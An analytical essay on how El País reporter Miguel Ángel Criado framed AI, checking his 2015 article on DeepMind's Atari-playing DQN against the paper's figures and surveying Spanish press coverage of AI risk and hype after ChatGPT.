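# How Miguel Ángel Criado of El País reports AI risk and AI hype

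## Criado's AI reporting before ChatGPT

Miguel Ángel Criado writes about science for the Spanish newspaper El País. He was writing for its science pages in February 2015 and still was in spring 2026, when GICD, a University of Murcia website that relays science headlines, listed his report on Neanderthals who gathered shellfish near Cartagena 115,000 years ago. CILAC, a Latin American science forum linked to UNESCO, lists ten of his articles from April and May 2023, on subjects as varied as bees near power lines and the sleep of elephant seals. Only one of the ten, about a brain-scan decoder, mentions artificial intelligence in its summary.

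A science reporter has to turn a technical paper or a company announcement into a story for people who will read neither. Framing is the choice of what to put first, whom to quote and which words to use, which together suggest how to judge the subject. Reports on AI can frame danger in different ways. Existential risk is the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, lost jobs or false information. Neither depends on the other. Juan Antonio Cordero, in *Enseñar a aprender a las máquinas* ("Teaching machines to learn"), argues that AI can deeply disrupt societies, and already does, without meeting the most extreme expectations. Hype means claims about what a system can do that go beyond the evidence. It can cause alarm as easily as enthusiasm, because exaggerating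 a machine's powers makes it seem both more impressive and more frightening.

Only one AI article from before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 has a confirmed Criado byline in an open copy. It is *Este programa juega mejor a los 'marcianitos' que un humano* ("This program plays Space Invaders better than a human"), published on 25 February 2015. El País ran other AI stories in those years, including one on a poker program a month earlier, but their bylines are unconfirmed, so they can't be used as evidence of his practice. A single article gives little basis for judging whether his framing changed after ChatGPT, and it can't establish a habit or show that he returns to the same experts. It can be checked closely, though, because the scientific paper and the company post behind it are both public.

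### The program in the story

The occasion was a 2015 paper in *Nature* by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind, a British AI company that Google had bought the year before. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* presented the deep Q-network, or DQN, a program that learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular in the 1980s.

DQN receives the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, along with the score, the number of lives left and the number of actions available. Nobody tells it which action fires and which one moves left. For each action the network outputs a number, Q, which estimates the points still to come if the program takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later points count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their value by 0.99. At the very start of training, every move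 is random. The share of random moves falls to one in ten over the first million frames, and the rest of the time the program takes the action with the highest Q. Without the random moves it would rarely find anything better than its first guesses.

Learning means correcting the estimates. Suppose the program takes action a in situation s, earns a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. It can then compare its old estimate, Q(s, a), with a better-informed one:

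target = r + 0.99 × (the highest Q among the actions available in s′)

If the old estimate was 5, the action earned 1 point and the best next action has a Q of 6, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94. Training then moves the network's estimate from 5 towards 6.94. Over millions of such corrections, a reward comes to affect the estimates for the earlier moves that led to it.

On its own, the method tends to be unstable. Consecutive frames look almost the same, and a network that learned from them in order would overreact to the most recent ones. Mnih and colleagues therefore had DQN store its most recent million frames and learn from small random batches of them, a technique called experience replay. They also computed the targets with a second copy of the network, which they updated only at intervals, so that the targets did not shift with every correction. They used the same design and settings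 for all 49 games but trained a separate network from scratch for each game, on the equivalent of about 38 days of play.

### An opening about machines that win

Before turning to the games, Criado writes that artificial intelligence is beating human intelligence step by step. He says that machines are better at chess and poker, that they are displacing surgeons in operating theatres, and that mathematical algorithms carry out 75% of the trades on the New York Stock Exchange. He then introduces DQN as the latest of these advances.

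He gives no source for the claim about surgeons, and it is hard to defend, because the surgical robots in common use in 2015 were instruments that a surgeon steered from a console. The trading figure probably comes from a 2013 paper in the journal *Scientific Reports*, which Criado links to but does not name. Even if the number is right, it barely supports his argument, because a program that splits a large order into small ones by fixed rules counts as a mathematical algorithm without outwitting anybody.

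The only present harm the article comes close to discussing is the displacement of surgeons. Criado quotes no surgeons or traders, and by the third sentence he has moved on to Google's new program. He introduces DeepMind warmly, writing that the company must have been doing something right, since Google bought it for almost 700 million euros after a hard fight with Facebook. That price shows what Google expected from DeepMind, not whether its programs work.

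### The results, and a figure ten times too large

Criado cites Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the paper's authors, for the results. Hassabis says that DQN outperformed earlier machine-learning systems in 43 of the 49 games and performed above 75% of the level of a professional human player in more than half of the games. Both statements match the paper, where Mnih and colleagues count 29 games in the second group.

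The quotations match, almost word for word, *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), a post by Kumaran and Hassabis published on Google's research blog the same day. The post includes the sentences about 43 games, about 75%, and about far-sighted strategies that earned the maximum score. In the article, the verbs "comments" and "adds" make the quotations look like answers in an interview. Hassabis may have sent the same wording to reporters, so the match does not prove that Criado copied the post. Either way, readers got the company's prepared text presented as a researcher's spoken comment. Like the post, the article calls the paper's "professional human games tester" a "professional human player", which sounds more like a champion.

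Criado should have questioned the 75% figure. Mnih and colleagues treat any result of 75% or more as broadly comparable with the human tester, and the "human-level" in their title depends on that threshold. In Ice Hockey, where the score is goals for minus goals against, the tester averaged 0.9, a narrow win, and DQN averaged −1.6, a loss. DQN's result still counts as human-level, at 79%, because the percentage is measured from random play, which averaged −11.2.

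This arithmetic also explains the most striking number in the article. In popular titles such as Boxing, Space Invaders, Video Pinball and Pong, Criado writes, DQN beat the human player and reached scores 25 times higher. The paper has a 25 in it, but it does not refer to points. Its results table uses a normalised score, on which random play is 0% and the human tester is 100%:

normalised score = 100 × (DQN − random) / (human − random)

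*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), a later paper on an improved version of the program, also lists the raw scores. In Video Pinball, random play earned 16,256.90 points on average, the human tester 17,297.60 and DQN 42,684.07. The normalised score is therefore 100 × 26,427.17 / 1,040.70, or 2,539%, which is where "25 times" comes from. In actual points, DQN scored about two and a half times as much as the human.

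The table below gives the same figures for the seven games that Criado names.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | DQN's points as a multiple of the human's | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,256.90 | 17,297.60 | 42,684.07 | 2.5 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.10 | 4.30 | 71.83 | 16.7 | 1,708% |
| Breakout | 1.70 | 31.80 | 401.20 | 12.6 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.70 | 9.30 | 18.90 | 2.0 | 132% |
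| Space Invaders | 148.00 | 1,652.30 | 1,975.50 | 1.2 | 121% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.30 | 15,693.40 | 2,311.00 | 0.15 | 13% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.00 | 4,366.70 | 0.00 | 0 | 0% |

A reader who takes the sentence literally, and knows that a person scores about 17,000 at Video Pinball, will picture a program scoring more than 430,000 points. DQN scored fewer than 43,000. The percentage is DQN's lead over random play divided by the human's lead, and it is so high mainly because the human scored only 6% more than random play. The figure is also fragile. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* also compares scores in games that start from positions in a human expert's play. In those games, random play averaged 20,452 points at Video Pinball, DQN 20,228 and the human 15,641, so DQN no longer beat random play and the human did worse than both. Criado could not have known this, since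 the paper appeared seven months after his article, but the formula was in the note under the results table in the *Nature* paper. The mistake is easy to make because the last column of that table gives DQN's performance "relative to the human games tester" as a percentage.

The headline and a sentence set apart from the main text leave a similar impression. According to that sentence, the algorithm faced 49 games and beat other algorithms and a professional human player. A quick reader could take this to mean that DQN won every game, but by the published scores it beat the human in 23 and trailed in 26. The headline is accurate, but DQN's margin at Space Invaders was about 20%, over one person who had practised each game for around two hours and played with the sound off. Space Invaders was also one of the five games, along with Pong and Breakout, on which Mnih and colleagues had tuned the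 program's settings. An editor may have written the headline and the separate sentence. In the body of the article, Criado notes that the research did not aim to show that DQN could beat humans.

### Rewards, Skinner and sleep

Criado is most impressed by how the program learns, and he explains it well. He uses Hassabis's example of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bar to knock down a wall of bricks. At first DQN moves the bar clumsily and loses many lives. After a few hundred attempts it breaks through the side of the wall, and the ball gets in behind and destroys the bricks from above. A reader with no mathematics can understand from this example what it means to learn from the score alone. The paper supports his account, as Mnih and colleagues describe tunnelling through the wall in this way as the best strategy in the game.

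He then traces reinforcement learning, the general method, to the behaviourist psychology of B. F. Skinner, in which people and animals change their behaviour in response to rewards and punishments. The comparison is Criado's own addition. The *Nature* paper cites Edward Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911) for the method's psychological roots and does not cite Skinner. The comparison works as an introduction because rewards strengthen actions in both cases. However, it leaves out the estimate of future reward, which allows DQN to give up a point now for several later.

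Criado's comparison with sleep is wrong. He writes that the algorithm goes over its past behaviour in its moments of rest, much as sleep helps the human brain, but DQN has no moments of rest. It draws on its stored frames throughout training, between moves. The mistake probably comes from the Google post, where Kumaran and Hassabis liken experience replay to a process in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that replays recent experience while the brain is at rest, "during rest periods (e.g., sleep)". Criado also writes that DQN never forgets its past actions, but the program overwrote its oldest frames once the memory was full, and most of what it had seen was gone by the end of training.

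These details support a larger claim in the first paragraph, that DQN learns almost as human beings do. Criado's verbs support it too. DQN "discovers" a trick that had seemed within reach only of a human, "knows" that its goal is the highest score and "reviews" its behaviour, while the bar in Breakout takes a siesta. Some of this is the ordinary language of the field, and Mnih and colleagues also write that the agent learns and discovers strategies. But knowing and resting are Criado's additions, and they suggest an inner life that the paper does not claim. A comparison of training times would have weakened the claim of human-like learning, because the human practised for two hours and the program played for 38 days.

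### The failures and the outside expert

In the ninth of the article's fifteen paragraphs, the tone changes, and Criado writes that DQN still has much to learn. He says it barely reached 10% of the human level in about ten games, such as Ms. Pac-Man, and could not score at all in Montezuma's Revenge. In fact, only five games fell below 10%, and Ms. Pac-Man was at 13%; a count of ten would have to include every game up to 32%. This error makes the program look worse, so his mistakes do not all favour the company. He also reports the researchers' statement that games that require longer-term planning remained a major challenge for every such program.

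Montezuma's Revenge shows why. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, descend again, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder before reaching a key that brings the first points. Random moves almost never produce that sequence, and without any reward DQN cannot correct its estimates. Discounting makes any game with distant rewards harder still. DQN chooses about fifteen actions a second, so a point one minute away counts for roughly a ten-thousandth of a point now. DQN's successors struggled with the game for years, according to Synced (2020). Then the program in *Go-Explore* (2019), which had some built-in knowledge of the game, solved nine levels on average. A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), passed the human world record of 1.2 million points.

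Criado suggests instead that the fault lies largely with humans, asking how anyone can teach a machine to learn properly if nobody really knows how the brain learns. He turns to the article's only outside expert, Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, and tells readers that Schölkopf took no part in the research. Schölkopf says that we know very little about how people actually learn, but that researchers have made enough progress on learning in the abstract to build systems that pick advertisements, robots that grasp objects and cars that avoid obstacles. If so little is known about human learning, there is little basis for the opening's claim that DQN learns almost as humans do.

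In his printed remarks, Schölkopf does not check any of DeepMind's results either, or discuss the 43 games, the choice of human tester or the 75% threshold. He provides context and then a motive for Google. Near the end, Criado cites the Google post, in which Kumaran and Hassabis write that such technology should lead to more useful products and invite readers to imagine asking the Google app to carry out any complex task. He includes this but omits their hopes for discoveries in climate science, physics, medicine and genomics. He ends with Schölkopf, who explains that Google's business is to collect data from people, build predictive models from it and make money from those models, so a small improvement in them can bring large profits.

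This is the most critical passage in the article, and it is about Google's interest in the work. Criado does not question how well DQN performs or ask whether collecting people's data harms them, and he does not discuss regulation or existential risk. Those omissions are unremarkable in a news story about a program that plays Atari games. But he opened the article with machines overtaking people in the operating theatre and on the stock exchange, and he never returns to what that would mean for them.

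## AI risk in the Spanish-language press since ChatGPT, and Criado's part in it

Only one AI article from after ChatGPT's release has a confirmed Criado byline. CILAC posted it on 1 May 2023 under the headline "A decoder reads the thoughts recorded by a brain scanner". According to a one-sentence summary, the system uses artificial intelligence to capture the meaning of sentences more than their exact words. The headline and summary are not enough to judge whether his framing changed after November 2022.

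They can still be compared with the science. The description fits a decoder that Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published in *Nature Neuroscience* the same day. Three volunteers each spent 16 hours in a scanner listening to stories. For each volunteer, the researchers built a model that predicts brain activity from the meaning of the words heard. To decode a new recording, a language model, an early relative of the one behind ChatGPT, generates possible next words. The program predicts the brain activity each option would produce and keeps the options that best match the recording. The scanner measures blood flow, which responds over several seconds, so each reading combines the responses to many words, and the decoder recovers a paraphrase. When a speaker in one story said she didn't have her driving licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence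 about a woman who had not even started learning to drive.

The one-line summary gets this right, but the headline overstates the result. "Reads the thoughts" suggests a machine that would work on anybody, but a decoder trained on one volunteer did little better than chance on another, and volunteers could spoil its output by silently counting or naming animals. An editor may have chosen the headline, and the English is probably a translation. Still, like the 2015 article on DQN, the headline describes a machine's performance in terms of the human mind. Neither line mentions the obvious danger to mental privacy, though a summary this short has room for little besides the result.

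A second El País article, *Breakthrough experiment succeeds in making a machine relate concepts as humans do*, would make a closer comparison if Criado wrote it, but the University of Barcelona's bioethics site lists it without an author. The experiment, published in *Nature*, concerned systematic generalisation, the ability to learn a new concept and combine it with familiar ones. For example, a person who learns an invented verb can immediately understand what it means to do it twice. Sceptics had argued for 35 years that neural networks lacked this ability and so could not serve as models of the human mind.

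Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), a collection of expert comments for journalists, describes what seems to be the same experiment more carefully. In it, the two researchers "claim to have demonstrated" the ability, and Teodoro Calonge, a computer scientist at the University of Valladolid, calls the article ingenious. In the El País headline the experiment simply "succeeds", and according to the line below it, tools such as ChatGPT could learn faster and more cheaply. Neither line mentions a harm. The comparison to human learning recalls the opening of Criado's 2015 article, but such comparisons are common in presenting this kind of research, and without a byline the El País piece is evidence only about his newspaper.

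### How Spanish news sites explained AI

Some of what looks like Criado's own style may be common in Spanish journalism. De Lara (2022), in *Retos de la divulgación de la inteligencia artificial en los cibermedios españoles*, examined how well online news explained AI. She analysed twenty items from Spanish-language digital outlets, all containing the term "inteligencia artificial", and asked ten press professionals for their opinions. She submitted the study in December 2021, so the coverage it describes predates ChatGPT.

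She criticised the items for using language that a broad public would struggle to follow, having little connection with people's daily lives and treating the subject without much depth. Each of the twenty items accounts for five percentage points of any result, so the sample is too small to rank newspapers or measure how common a fault was, but it suggests that the faults were easy to find.

Phrases such as "learns as humans do" mattered because many readers knew little about AI and would take them literally. De Lara cites a survey of 1,500 people in which 62% did not know what AI was and 60% believed it was a robot. She also recalls an interview with Nuria Oliver, a Spanish AI researcher who had asked people in the street what AI was. Most said they did not know the term, and those who claimed to know it associated it with Chinese robots.

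Álvarez Cantalapiedra begins *Luces, sombras y riesgos de la inteligencia artificial* with the connection to everyday life that de Lara found missing. His examples include search engines, shopping platforms, translation tools, thermostats and wristbands that measure vital signs. He stresses that AI is already present in people's lives, silently and almost out of sight. This opening is much less dramatic than a contest between a person and a machine, and it leads more naturally to questions about who runs these systems and what they collect.

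De Lara also argues that a journalist needs several sources, because otherwise a report may become a transcription of one version of events, possibly from an interested party. She passes on advice from a 2018 report by the Reuters Institute at Oxford on British coverage, which recommended avoiding sensationalism and including academics, activists, politicians and officials in the discussion.

### The vocabulary of El País

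Ortega Garrido (2024), in a chapter of *IA, educación y medios de comunicación*, studied 40 texts about ChatGPT that El País published in the year after the chatbot's release, from November 2022 to November 2023. Thirty were news items, six were opinion articles, three were interviews and one was an editorial. The texts total 40,373 words.

He then looked for keywords, meaning words that are much more frequent in these texts than in ordinary Spanish. For comparison he used a general collection of billions of words from the web. The scores he reports follow the standard formula of Sketch Engine, the program he worked with:

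score = (uses per million in the El País texts + 1) / (uses per million in general Spanish + 1)

For example, the phrase "histeria digital" ("digital hysteria") occurs twice in the 46,332 tokens, a rate of 43.17 per million. If it never occurs in the general collection, its score is 44.17 / 1, or 44.17, the score in his table. Two uses, possibly in a single article, are therefore enough to make a phrase look highly characteristic of a newspaper's coverage. The raw counts are more informative than the scores, so the table below gives the counts for the main dangers.

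| Term in the El País texts | Uses |
|---|---|
| ciberseguridad (cybersecurity) | 20 |
| automatización (automation) | 15 |
| desinformación (disinformation) | 9 |
| sesgo (bias) | 8 |
| deepfakes (realistic faked images, video or sound) | 6 |
| de puestos de trabajo (of jobs) | 6 |
| amenaza para la humanidad (threat to humanity) | 2 |
| amenaza existencial (existential threat) | 2 |

Ortega Garrido concludes that the coverage leaned towards problems, risks and threats but also included some benefits. Security was the leading theme, followed by the effect on jobs, especially the replacement of intellectual work. The counts support his findings on themes. These fixed phrases for existential risk were rare, although writers can discuss extinction in other words.

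The evidence for a negative lean is weaker. His main table contains 23 words he selected from a list of 1,000, so the balance between good and bad depends partly on his selection. Some words count on both sides. "Automatización" sometimes refers to relief from repetitive tasks and sometimes to the loss of jobs. "Risk of artificial intelligence" and "advantage of artificial intelligence" occur three times each. One of his negative examples, "compartir" ("to share"), is probably a software error. It has a score of 102.5 from five uses, which would require this everyday verb to appear less than once in ten million words of general Spanish.

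He also counts "apocalíptico", "catastrofista" and "agorero" (a prophet of doom) among the signs of an uncertain future. But in the passages he quotes, these words describe a group of people. In an opinion article in November 2023, the lawyer Miriam González Durántez contrasted the "apocalyptic" camp, which sees only dangers, with a utopian camp that sees only opportunities. Ricardo de Querol drew nearly the same contrast the next day in an article about a television series. A writer who divides the debate this way can take the sensible middle position without assessing the pessimists' arguments.

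The sample is also a weakness. Ortega Garrido describes its forty texts as practically everything El País published on ChatGPT that year, but forty seems few for a large daily newspaper. The five he cites individually, none of them by Criado, all appeared between 21 and 25 November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. If the rest date from around the same days, the study describes the newspaper's reaction to a corporate crisis more than its coverage over a year.

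Ortega Garrido analyzed the news items and opinion pieces separately and found no revealing difference in their language, though with only six opinion pieces he could have missed a real difference. Still, the two may well have shared a vocabulary, because reporters and columnists were reacting to the same events, including a public argument over whether to stop AI development.

### Which risk is real, and who is responsible

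That argument began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, whether all jobs should go to machines and whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. They wanted laboratories to use the pause to agree on shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause.

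Oliver replied in the opinion pages of El País on 3 May 2023, under a headline that called the pause "questionable". Her objection carries weight because she has spent her career in the field and has a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But someone can think the danger from AI is serious and still oppose a pause, because they doubt that rival companies and countries would all stop or that six months would be long enough to achieve anything.

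Kiko Llaneras, a data journalist at El País, argues in the headline of an interview, *Kiko Llaneras, periodista de datos (El País)*, that attention to AI's dangers should not overshadow its potential for discovery. Llaneras trained as an engineer and spent a decade researching mathematical models of bacteria, which may help explain why he chooses scientific discovery as the benefit to emphasise. He does not dismiss the risks, and in a November 2023 El País article on OpenAI, which Ortega Garrido quotes, he wrote that giving these algorithms more freedom raises alarms.

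Optimism about AI attracted criticism too. In *Desmitificar la inteligencia artificial*, an opinion piece for the newspaper ABC, De Torres and Gómez-Pallete (2024) compare the belief that AI will solve every problem, from the climate crisis to traffic accidents, to the belief that a full moon drives people mad. They call both myths because people credit AI and the moon with qualities they do not have. They are right that no technology will solve everything, but few serious advocates claim that AI will. Specific promises, such as a better weather forecast or a new drug, are harder to judge, and a reporter has to check them one at a time.

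By September 2026 much of the discussion concerned who should be held responsible for the harm AI causes. In *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, an interview by del Castillo (2026) for the news site elDiario.es, Canton insists that AI is "not going to kill us all" and that the real risk comes from people with bad intentions. He runs AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre, but the headline mentions only his former post at Meta and the public one appears in the line below, so his authority seems to come from the industry. His account covers fraud and deliberate disinformation well, but not biased decisions or lost jobs, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

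The day before, the same site had published *La IA se ha caído de un guindo*, a column in which Artigas (2026) blames the companies. She argues that the industry had known about the risks of its products for years and had spent that time avoiding supervision. The title uses a Spanish idiom, falling out of a cherry tree, that describes someone improbably naive. Carme Artigas helped negotiate the European Union's AI Act as Spain's secretary of state for artificial intelligence, so she has direct knowledge of the companies' lobbying but also a law to defend. If she is right, a company's warnings about its own technology deserve as much scrutiny as its boasts.

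López Blanco (2026) took the argument about responsibility further in *La inteligencia artificial*, a November essay for the magazine Letras Libres. He locates the risk in the judgement of those who design, launch and manage AI systems, not in any supposed will of the machines, and concludes that regulation should target people rather than algorithms.

This is a useful correction to a common way of writing. Ortega Garrido collected El País phrases about algorithms that "threaten our jobs" and the "sins" that algorithms already commit, although it is an employer who decides to replace a worker. But a machine can be dangerous without having a will. DQN had no will, and it still found ways to raise its score that nobody had taught it. A far more capable system with a badly chosen goal could do great damage in the same way, and many arguments for existential risk depend on this possibility, not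 on malice. López Blanco's conclusion can still hold, since people choose the goals and decide when to release the system. His reason for setting the machines aside is weaker, because rules for people may have to include limits on what a system can do.

### Criado's articles beside the rest

Criado's 2015 article quotes one person from DeepMind and one from outside the company. There is no comparable count of company and outside voices in El País after ChatGPT. Ortega Garrido found that most of the keywords were names, including those of experts, politicians and the technology's designers, and that company names such as OpenAI and Alphabet also stood out. He also found the phrase "de la Universidad de" ("of the University of") six times, which he takes as a sign that reporters consulted academics.

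A simple count would be unfair to a science reporter. Anyone who covers a journal paper is expected to quote its authors, even if they work for a company, whereas a columnist need not quote anybody. A better test, based on De Lara's warning about interested sources, is whether someone independent examined the claim. Criado did quote an independent scientist in 2015, but the published remarks are about human learning and Google's business, not the results.

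Criado's explanations compare well with those in de Lara's sample. A reader without technical training can follow his account of how DQN learned to play Breakout, and the summary of the brain-decoder article briefly conveys the main point about the method. His weakness in 2015 was with numbers, and plain language can hide numerical errors. The phrase "25 times higher" is wrong but easy to understand, so it would meet de Lara's demand for accessible language and fail her demand for rigour.

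The harms differ more, largely because of the date and the type of article. Disinformation and deepfakes were prominent in El País's ChatGPT coverage, but they did not apply to a 2015 report on a program that could only produce moves in a game. Jobs are the only concern that clearly appears in both, since Criado opened with machines displacing surgeons. He treated this as evidence of progress and moved on, whereas the later texts often treated automation as a problem in itself. On responsibility, he came closest to Artigas's column when his outside expert explained how Google makes money from people's data.
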